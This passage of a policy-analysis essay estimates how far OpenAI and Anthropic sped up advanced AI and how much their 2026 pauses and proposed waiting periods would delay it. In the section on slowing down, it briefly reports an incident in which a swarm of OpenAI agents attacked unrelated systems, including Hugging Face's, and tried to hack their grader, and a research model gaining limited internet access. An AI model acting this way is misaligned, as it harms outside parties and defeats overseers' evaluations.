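For the invented lab this gives 0.5 × 0.25 × 1 × 365 = 46 days, close to the exact 49. Here is how far each uncertain quantity moves the exact result when the others stay at their starting values:

| Quantity | Range | Delay |
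|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.2 to 1 | 20 to 91 days |
| The lab's share | 18% to 36% | 35 to 73 days |
| Part of the lost input that rivals replace | none to all | 49 to 0 days |
| Drop in rivals' own investment | none to 10% | 49 to 65 days |

λ has the widest range in days, but only because the table holds the field's input constant. If the input triples every year, any λ between 0.2 and 1 gives a delay of between 6 and 13 days for a stop that begins now. Replacement can bring the delay down to zero in either case, so it is the most important unknown, and it is also one of the least studied. Estimating it would require knowing where a lab's researchers, chips and customers go after it stops, and how much of what rivals gain they spend on research. The companies involved have most of these records, but outsiders can see only a few of the larger chip contracts and the moves of well-known researchers.

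## Whether OpenAI and Anthropic brought advanced AI forward

One lab has clearly moved first several times, and the dates show how long the others took to follow, which is some evidence of how fast rivals would replace a lab that stopped. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2021, a group of OpenAI researchers who had built GPT-3 left to found Anthropic. Critics say these researchers sped AI up considerably while warning about its dangers. The usual defense is that somebody else would have done the same work soon afterwards.

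### GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier dense language model. Its design was close to that of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion. Its size was new, and so was the reason to expect a larger model to perform better. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers had published scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's errors decrease as developers add parameters, training text and computing power.

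Google probably had the resources to train a model like GPT-3. Ben Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) lists 1.1 × 10²³ training operations for Google's chatbot Meena, from January 2020, which is over a third of GPT-3's 3 × 10²³. But Google used that computing power to train a much smaller model.

The nearest comparable model was Gopher, which DeepMind trained in November and December 2020. How far behind it was depends on which dates one compares:

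| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| End of GPT-3's training (October 2019, estimated) | End of Gopher's training (December 2020) | 14 months |
| Publication of GPT-3 (May 2020) | End of Gopher's training (December 2020) | 7 months |
| Publication of GPT-3 (May 2020) | Publication of Gopher (December 2021) | 19 months |

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the summary of Cottier's project, uses a gap of seven months, measured from the publication of the GPT-3 paper to when DeepMind finished its own model. The gap between OpenAI finishing GPT-3 and DeepMind finishing its model was about twice as long. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, came 23 months after the paper.

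DeepMind built Gopher partly in response to GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that his new colleagues had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The earlier start was also connected to OpenAI. According to the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about the company, Irving brought a memo arguing for larger language models.

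Cottier estimated that publishing GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling by six months, with a 90% interval from 1 to 18. One input was how far GPT-3 had arrived ahead of expectations, which he calculated as a weighted average of three figures:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The 25-month figure is based on when an average large model would have used as much computing power as GPT-3. The 2-month figure is based on the same kind of trend, but allows for the most expensive models often using ten times the average. The 12-month figure comes from an offhand remark by one researcher. The first two figures differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how unusual a model has to be to count as a surprise, and more data on release dates wouldn't settle that question.

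### Why the interval is usually a lower bound

Suppose a leader gets a result in month 0 and a follower gets it in month 7. If the follower worked independently, it would have succeeded in month 7 anyway, so the leader brought the result forward by seven months. If the follower started because of the leader's success, or borrowed its methods, it would have taken longer alone, perhaps 13 months or 30. How much longer can't be worked out from the dates. The leader therefore brought the result forward by at least seven months, assuming that no third developer would have come first.

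By this logic, Cottier's numbers are inconsistent. He also estimates that without OpenAI's papers, someone else would have taken six months to discover a model like GPT-3. But even with the papers, DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after GPT-3's publication. If the papers saved it six months, it would have taken 13 without them. Six months makes more sense as an estimate for rediscovering the scaling laws, which could have happened before anyone trained a large model.

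The interval can also overstate how much the winner sped things up. A lab that has lost a race may drop its own version or delay it to add something new, so the next model appears later than it would have without the winner. Cottier considered this possibility for GPT-3 and thought it less than 50% likely, because no comparable paper appeared in the following six months.

### ChatGPT

Anthropic already had a similar chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, about six months or more before ChatGPT came out, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Claude wasn't a response to ChatGPT, but it is only weak evidence that such a chatbot would have existed without OpenAI, because Anthropic was led by people who had built GPT-3 at OpenAI.

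ChatGPT's release was new in that anyone could use it for free in a web browser. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Google's leaders declared a "code red" and later merged the company's two main AI labs. Anthropic began offering Claude to the public, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had shrunk. Since both companies were reacting to ChatGPT, their release dates aren't evidence of how long the public would have waited for a good chatbot without it.

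OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its scores serve as rewards for training the first model. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, had developed it as a step toward making AI safe.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends that decision, arguing that imitating good examples works nearly as well and that commercial developers would have adopted RLHF eventually. He guesses that he was among the 100 people who accelerated AI most in those years, but not among the top 10. He estimates that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days, but he calls them wild guesses.

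In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that ChatGPT alone had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He credited most of its success to RLHF, which he considered almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded more because its interface was convenient and because most people hadn't yet noticed how good language models had become. He argued that they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so if he was right, the effect of ChatGPT's release was limited to a few months. GPT-4 was also OpenAI's work, so his argument doesn't limit the effect of the company's work as a whole.

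Two earlier OpenAI models allow a rough test of how much RLHF mattered. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. Another commenter had tried long dialogues with text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT clearly better. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data.

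The dispute over money was smaller than it looked. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that and estimated that such an increase for one year would bring advanced AI forward by less than a week. He estimated one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole. The production function for research gives a similar result for the extra investment, with 2–5% more input for a year adding four to nine days of progress if λ is 0.5.

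Habryka thought this money would go more directly into advanced AI than most, and might have three to five times the effect per dollar. That would still mean a speedup of only 11 to 45 days. The speedup would be much longer only if ChatGPT raised investment for many years, not just one. That is plausible, because companies committed far more money to AI after 2023, but nobody knows how much of the increase would have happened anyway as the models improved.

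### The founding of Anthropic

Anthropic's founders took skills and ideas from OpenAI to a new company. One forum commenter guessed that they had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, about six months after starting. That would be faster than any other lab, but they were repeating their own work, so it doesn't show how quickly outsiders could have done it.

Anthropic's founders would presumably have kept working on AI, at OpenAI or elsewhere, if they hadn't started the company. Starting it may even have slowed AI down at first by splitting a productive team. But it also brought in money, including $8 billion from Amazon, and gave OpenAI a strong competitor. In 2023 Anthropic introduced a version of Claude that could read 100,000 tokens at once, about three times as many as ChatGPT. In October 2024 it released a model that could operate a computer by clicking and typing. OpenAI followed with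 its own agent, Operator, in January 2025. The three-month gap is too short to tell whether OpenAI was copying Anthropic or had already been working on the same idea.

One critic estimated in 2023 that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mainly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. A defender of safety-focused labs replied that releasing a product earlier doesn't bring advanced AI forward by the same amount. The defender argued that OpenAI's researchers would have kept working if the company had held ChatGPT back for three months, and that the companies that mattered most already had plenty of money. This is a strong objection to the size of the estimate, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect, since earlier hype can attract people and chips sooner.

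### Estimates in years

The fullest case against the people who built GPT-3 relies heavily on Hao's reporting, and the critic who wrote it says it isn't a balanced analysis. Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips at once, when most researchers considered a few dozen a large number. OpenAI could do this because of Microsoft's $1 billion investment. Bill Gates had been skeptical of that deal until OpenAI showed him an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019. After GPT-3 came out, Google's research chief, Jeff Dean, proposed pooling computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders refused until ChatGPT alarmed them.

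A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion without showing what the technology would be good for. Chinese developers built models of roughly GPT-3's size before ChatGPT, including Huawei's PanGu-alpha and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. But these models came after GPT-3 and cost far less than $1 billion, so they don't refute the researcher's claim.

This is good evidence that other companies with enough money were slow to act. The critic concludes that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but calls that a guess. The record supports the view that such a product would have come substantially later without OpenAI, but we can't tell from it whether Google would have changed its mind in one year or five.

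A commenter on LessWrong went further, arguing that advanced AI would arrive 5 to 10 years later if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped. The commenter thought everyone else was following the three labs, pursuing dead ends or not seriously trying. The main example was OpenAI's o1. Many people had been experimenting with reinforcement learning for reasoning, but large investments began only after OpenAI showed that it worked.

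At the end of 2025, the three labs had about 74% of the computing power of the five largest American labs. Suppose they left for good and took that share of research input with them. Under the production function with λ at 0.5, three years of progress would then take the remaining labs almost six years, a delay of about three years. With λ at 1, it would take over eleven, a delay of over eight. But if the remaining labs tripled their input every year, they would replace the lost input within 15 months, and the delay couldn't be longer than that, whatever λ is. The estimate of 5 to 10 years therefore depends on investment growing much more slowly without the three leaders.

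Moonshot's K3.1 Pro has since weakened the claim that nobody else is capable, though not the claim that everyone else follows the three labs.

The published guesses run from days to years partly because each asks about a different event:

| What did not happen | What would come later | Delay | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | A few days | His guess about his share of progress |
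| ChatGPT's release | Advanced AI | 1 to 4 weeks | Guesses about investment and its effects |
| Publication of GPT-3 | DeepMind's and Google's similar models | 6 months (1 to 18) | Dates, trends and interviews, combined by judgment |
| Anthropic's founding | Advanced AI | 3 to 5 months | A guess about OpenAI's release decisions |
| OpenAI's founding | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years | Reporting on what other companies refused to fund |
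| All further work at three leading labs | Advanced AI | 5 to 10 years | A judgment about everyone else's abilities |

Only the GPT-3 estimate starts from dated comparisons, and it concerns the next similar model, not advanced AI. All the estimates for advanced AI rest on intuition about how an early release affects years of later research.

### Cheaper hardware and earlier warning

Defenders of the labs point out that most of the ideas were already public. Anyone could use the transformer, and training one to predict text was a natural thing to try. Rethink Priorities found that Google and DeepMind had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3, but held back because they didn't know how useful such models were or how reliably they improved with size. This supports the claim that others could have built one, but it also means that OpenAI supplied the knowledge they lacked.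 Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that somebody would inevitably have reached the same scale, but she couldn't say when.

Falling costs would have made it easier for someone else to try. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later. Nvidia's newer chips, up to six times as efficient, account for part of the difference. DeepMind's later finding about how to balance a model's size against its training data would have cut the cost of matching GPT-3 by another factor of three. At such prices, many companies could have run the experiment without a billion-dollar investor, so a delay of a decade or more is hard to believe. But some of the tools and findings that made replication cheaper came from people building on GPT-3.

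Christiano also argues that developers would eventually make up part of any delay. If they had scaled up later, they would have had better chips and could have progressed faster and more abruptly. He would prefer that training the first transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because the higher cost would leave less room for a sudden jump. He thinks such effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. Critics answer that the AI boom itself led Nvidia and its suppliers to expand production and develop better chips, so a later boom would also have delayed the hardware. Neither side has estimated how much of the improvement in chips came from the boom.

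The last defense is that early releases warned society. ChatGPT showed millions of people what language models could do, and the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause followed less than four months later, in March 2023. Researchers could also study the risks on real systems instead of imagined ones. The increase in attention is well documented. Whether that attention was worth the lost time depends on what people did with the warning, and no lab paused in response to the letter.

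### Anthropic's position from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Its decision to hold Claude back in 2022 was consistent with that policy. Anthropic also acknowledged a difficult trade-off. Safety research needs powerful models, and a company that is too cautious ends up studying outdated ones, but building powerful models can speed up the technology the company is worried about.

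Anthropic's plans were already more ambitious than many readers gathered from the essay. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on an investor document in which the company proposed to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a repost of the essay, recalled an employee saying the company wanted to be near the front but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. The commenter thought OpenAI and Anthropic were already accelerating each other.

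A summary posted under *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* contains a stronger complaint. Anthropic's leaders allegedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, then released Claude 3 Opus and other models that advanced the frontier, without clearly admitting that the policy had changed. Private impressions are hard to check, but the public record does show a change. Anthropic held back its model in 2022 and was leading several general rankings by late 2026.

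In November 2026, Amodei conceded that being ahead speeds up the field and that Anthropic had surely made many mistakes in handling this. He still considers the tradeoff worthwhile because he believes that the risk from AI depends on how people build it, and that a leading company can change how its competitors build it. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

It is supposed to work partly through hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Other labs can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and customers and the press sometimes add similar pressure. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

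At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei gave an example with publicly known dates. Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy in September 2023, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. Other companies followed within months, including OpenAI, which published a comparable framework that December. However, the British government had asked AI companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's policy wasn't the only pressure on them. Critics also doubt that the policy was worth copying, because it treats continued scaling as the normal course and stopping as the exception.

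In notes on the 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it didn't discuss the strong incentives to accelerate that founders, investors and employees would have, or why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's account of hiring at least partly answers the second objection. His examples of lost revenue show that Anthropic sometimes resisted those incentives, but not how often it gave in.

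Amodei also says that the Race to the Top works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. That makes the trade harder to defend. If Anthropic could have influenced its competitors from second or third place, the benefit of leading is only the extra influence, which has to outweigh the acceleration. The spread of scaling policies doesn't show whether it does, because it began in 2023, when Anthropic, by its own account, had only recently started to release its models.

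## The 2026 pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

The estimates for GPT-3 and ChatGPT concern labs that moved first. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work. These pauses are closer to what people mean when they argue that stopping would change nothing, though neither lab stopped everything and the pauses lasted only weeks. Forecasters have used a model of AI research to estimate the delay from Anthropic's steps, but outsiders know little more about OpenAI's pauses than their dates.

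### What Anthropic held back

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and usually takes the most computing power. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and its alignment (how reliably it pursues the aims its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the models already on sale stayed available, and that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

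The second step was a waiting period during which a lab may not use a newly trained model to develop its successors. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, and it calls this an experiment. The commitment covers only research on making future models more capable, so Anthropic's safety researchers can use a new model at once. Amodei also wants legislation that would require frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen the wait.

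In a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". He reasoned that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One commenter on the post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks and chips on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. The risk of exposure gives some protection against an outright lie, but less against a company presenting an ordinary gap in its schedule as a sacrifice.

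Outsiders could check such claims better if labs published how they use their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes audited disclosures, perhaps every two weeks. In its example, a lab spends 64% of its computing power on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. If Anthropic published such figures, a fall in the share spent on making models more capable between November and January would be good evidence that it had slowed down.

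### A model of research that speeds itself up

The AI Futures Project's model describes a loop. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets out the main steps as they appear in two earlier models, one by the researcher Tom Davidson and one by Epoch AI, and the newer model has the same basic structure:

1. Researchers, AI models and the chips used for experiments supply the research input.
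2. Research input makes software more efficient, so that training a model to a given capability takes less computing power. The equation for this step is a relative of the production function for research.
3. Software efficiency multiplied by the computing power used in training gives "effective compute".
4. More effective compute produces more capable models, which do more of the research in step 1.

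If software becomes three times as efficient in a year and the lab trains with 2.8 times as much computing power, effective compute grows 8.4-fold. The model fixes the growth of computing power at about 2.8-fold a year, so AI assistance can speed up only software progress.

Capable models help with research in two ways. They write code, and they acquire what the forecasters call research taste, the judgment that picks the most useful experiments. The AI Futures Project uses three milestones to mark how far this has gone:

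- With an Automated Coder, the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
- With a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. At this point AI research is fully automated.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate nearly all white-collar work.

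The forecasters have to decide how much effective compute each milestone requires. They first used METR's time horizons for the Automated Coder, but nobody knows what length of task an AI must be able to complete to replace an engineering team. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. They estimate how quickly the uplift minus one doubles and extend that trend. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the first doubling raises their speedup to 2 times and the second raises it to 3 times.

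### The estimated delays

Lifland used the model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's steps and of the longer wait that Amodei proposes. A day later, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, published estimates for superintelligence, a later milestone:

| Step | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
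| 60-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 5 months | not estimated |

Lifland gives one pair of figures for the whole range of 60 to 90 days (about 2 months for SAR and 3.5 to 5 months for TED-AI), so the split between the last two rows is approximate. The figures are medians of very wide distributions. For the six-week pretraining delay, the model's median delay in reaching dangerous capabilities is only two to three days, which Lifland considers slightly too low.

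Gould and Bostock's delays are somewhat longer, but their milestone comes later, so the two sets of results are consistent. But they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement is no evidence that the model is right.

### Why a late training run costs so little

While Anthropic waits to start pretraining, its researchers can keep running experiments, preparing data and improving algorithms. A run that starts in January benefits from this work and should produce a better model than one that started in November. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls these stored-up improvements an "algorithmic overhang" and, partly for this reason, proposes restricting the use of new models instead of their training.

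The main loss is the help that the new model would have given to research. If it would make research *g* times as fast as it is with the current model, then each day without it wastes 1 − 1/*g* of a day:

delay = wait × (1 − 1/*g*)

If the next model made research 6% faster, a 42-day wait would delay progress by 2.4 days, about what Lifland found. If it doubled the speed of research, the delay would be 21 days. So the delay is short only if the next model would speed up Anthropic's own researchers modestly. The formula also leaves out anything that only a new pretraining run can provide. If a dangerous capability depended on that run, it could arrive up to six weeks late.

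A single 14-day wait also costs little, but a lab that follows the rule pays this cost with every new model. Suppose research becomes eight times as fast over several years. How much a 14-day wait costs in total depends on how the improvement arrives:

| The eightfold speed-up comes in | Delay per wait | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| One jump | 12 days | 12 days |
| Three doublings | 7 days | 21 days |
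| Thirty equal steps | 0.9 days | 28 days |

As the steps get smaller, the total approaches the length of the wait times the natural logarithm of the whole speed-up, or 14 × ln 8 = 29 days. Applying this rule in reverse to Lifland's median case suggests that research becomes about 2.7 times as fast on the way to SAR and about seven times as fast on the way to TED-AI. This reconstruction is rough, but it shows why the same wait delays the later milestone more.

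The rule overstates the effect of long waits. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days per day of waiting, but a 60-day wait delays it by only 2.1 days per day of waiting. Long waits slow research, so the model a lab is allowed to use is less far behind its newest one.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a simpler calculation. If six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that point by 84 days. He chose assumptions favorable to Anthropic, including that all progress stops during each wait. If research instead continued at half the speed that the new model would allow, the delay would be 42 days.

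### One lab or all of them

The example run that Lifland links to has a single "leading lab" in the United States and a Chinese competitor, and the milestones depend on what a leading company's AI can do. So the medians are probably best read as the delay to a lab that waits. They apply to the whole field only if every lab close to the leader also waits.

If Anthropic waited alone, the delay to the field could not exceed Anthropic's lead over the next lab. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best releases in the summer of 2026 were thirty days apart. With a lead of that length, the two-week setback to SAR would delay the field by two weeks, but a 126-day setback would delay it by only thirty days. With no lead, OpenAI would reach the milestone first, on the original date.

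That calculation ignores what OpenAI learns from Anthropic. Anthropic has 19% of the five largest American labs' computing power, so if the whole field shares its knowledge, stopping all of Anthropic's research for six weeks would delay the field by about four days (with λ at 0.5). Anthropic stopped much less than that, so the two to three days for the pretraining delay are a plausible estimate of the effect on the field, though Lifland's method doesn't measure that effect directly.

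This explains how Amodei and Lifland can describe the same six weeks so differently. A lab that releases its next model six weeks late may fall behind its competitors and lose customers, even though the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

### How far to trust the model

The model's recent record is poor. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

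The forecasters then kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. In these, the median date for SAR is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters now all expect SAR in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, but they have no firm explanation of why the model missed the acceleration. The new dates also depend heavily on METR's estimate, which covers one company and has a wide range.

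Another objection concerns research taste, which ronbodkin (2026) divides into two skills in *AI Takeoff*. The first is predicting whether an improvement in a small experiment will carry over to a large model, a skill developers can measure and train. The second is judging whether a better test score reflects something valuable, which is much harder to check. The AI Futures model lets research taste improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If the second skill improves by only half a standard deviation, ronbodkin's version of the model puts TED-AI in February 2029 instead of June 2027.

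The estimated delays of two to four weeks could hold despite the twenty-month difference, because each comes from comparing two runs of the same model, one with the wait and one without, so an error that shifts both dates equally cancels out. The estimates depend more on how much AI speeds up research. If it helps less than the forecasters assume, a lab loses less by not using its newest model. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that AI's work on its own successors will lead to the rapid takeoff that many researchers expect. If he is right, waiting periods would have even less effect than these estimates suggest, though there would also be less need for them.

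The estimates for waiting periods are probably also too high as predictions of what a lab would do. Lifland applied the 60-to-90-day wait to every small improvement from January 2027 and called that generous. Anthropic's commitment covers only models that advance the frontier, which could mean a few large steps instead of thirty small ones. In annawang's proposal, the wait for each saved version of a model starts when the lab files a digital fingerprint of it with an auditor. A lab can file many versions while training continues, so part of the wait is over by the time the model is finished.

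The line between the research the rule bans and the research it allows is also unclear. For instance, a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning may make the model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety, but admit that many cases are borderline. A lab loses less time to the wait if it permits more of this work.

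### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported. The rest of its training continued. In a second, broader pause from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, two weeks after OpenAI's first announcement. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, three weeks after the second pause ended. Fable 5.1 had probably finished training by July, and K3.1 Pro came out so soon after the pause that most of the work on it must have come earlier, so neither release should be read as a rival's gain from OpenAI's absence.

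If OpenAI had stopped all its research for the 11 days from September 20 to October 1, it would have delayed the field by less than two days, according to the production function with λ at 0.5 and OpenAI's share of the five labs' computing power at 28%. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is less than a tenth of a point on the ECI. OpenAI itself would have lost more, but still less than half a point. Epoch treats models within one point of each other as equal when it measures the Chinese gap, and a single model's score is often uncertain by several points.

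On the same assumptions, OpenAI would have to stop for about 26 days to fall one point behind its own trend, and for nearly six months to put the whole field one point behind. Even a one-point drop across the field would be hard to see. Labs release models irregularly, so a model that appeared a month late might look like an ordinary change of schedule. The field was also speeding up at the time, and faster progress elsewhere could hide the loss altogether.

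The changes OpenAI made after the second pause may matter more than the pause itself. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. How long the review takes is unknown, but if it is usually a week or two, OpenAI has in effect adopted a short waiting period for every model.

### Spending the American lead on caution

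In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it had become better at helping build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

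Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Second, labs in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

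In this plan, the democratic countries slow down together and keep their lead over China. The November essay supports talks with China but opposes loosening export controls, because Amodei considers it essential that authoritarian states don't build advanced AI first. Coordination among American labs keeps any one of them from losing ground to the others, but all of them could still lose ground to Moonshot or DeepSeek.

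Gould and Bostock point out that the wait Amodei proposes would not produce the delay of a year or two that he wants. A 60-day wait produces a delay of about a third of a year. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months, and the actual wait would have to be longer because longer waits are less effective per day. An earlier AI Futures Project proposal was considerably stricter, and would have allowed labs to use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

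Another option is to limit the share of their computing power that labs spend on making models more capable. In a shorter post with the same title as their full proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year. The lab in their example spends 64%, so it would have to cut this spending by over three quarters. The cap would reduce research input from the first day, whereas a waiting period does little until AI is contributing a large share of the research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer the cap but think combining the two would be best.

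Lifland thinks that even a year would not be enough, and that the slowdown would have to last far longer than the American lead. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

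The disagreement is partly about how much safety research remains, which neither side has a good way to measure. If researchers could make advanced AI safe with one more year of work, a lead of 6 to 12 months would cover much of that time, but it would cover almost none of it if they need ten years.

The usual objection to any American slowdown is that it helps China, and the arithmetic supports this if Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. A 60-to-90-day wait at every American lab would grow into a delay of 3.5 to 5 months by the time of TED-AI. That is shorter than the 6-to-12-month lead Amodei describes, but at least roughly as long as the two to four months by which K3.1 Pro trailed on one index.

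Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slower American progress would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. How much this helps depends on the share of Chinese progress that comes from American work. Suppose China is seven months behind at the old pace and the American labs cut their speed in half:

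| Share of Chinese speed that depends on American labs | Chinese speed after the slowdown | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14 months |
| One quarter | 87.5% | 19 months |
| One half | 75% | 28 months |

The table assumes that the part of Chinese speed that depends on American work falls by half as soon as the American labs slow down, although existing American models would still help for a while. In every row, this dependence reduces how much of their lead the American labs lose by slowing down, but at these speeds China still catches up eventually.

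Parrack is more optimistic because the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, and he expects that advantage to speed up American research as chips do more of scientists' work. He also considers a case in which China pools its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. If no American lab had more than a quarter of American computing power, each would have at most about twice as much as the Chinese project.

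Theft complicates the objection further. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American lab trains a SAR in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. Stealing the weights could immediately erase a lead of many months. Anthropic said that improving the security of its weights was a main reason for the six-week delay. If the extra time prevented such a theft, the delay would have preserved more of the American lead than it used up.

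### Going first without an agreement

Anthropic is willing to wait 14 days on its own, but proposes the longer wait only as a rule that also binds its competitors. Häggström objects that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whether or not others join in. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). By his reasoning, the small size of the delay does not excuse Anthropic, because it could choose a much longer one.

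A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic by supposing an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic develops advanced AI first, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. On those odds, if Anthropic's stopping only changes who develops it first, then stopping lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

The answer changes if a stop might persuade others. Suppose the chance of a good outcome would be 90% if Anthropic's example led to a general slowdown and 60% if nobody followed. Stopping would then beat the 80% chance from continuing only if a general slowdown were more than two thirds likely, because 60 + 30 × ⅔ = 80. If Anthropic considered its rival nearly as careful as itself, and so raised the 60% to 75%, the threshold would fall to one third. All these probabilities are guesses, but the second example shows how much the case against stopping unilaterally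 depends on Anthropic's belief that it is safer than its competitors.
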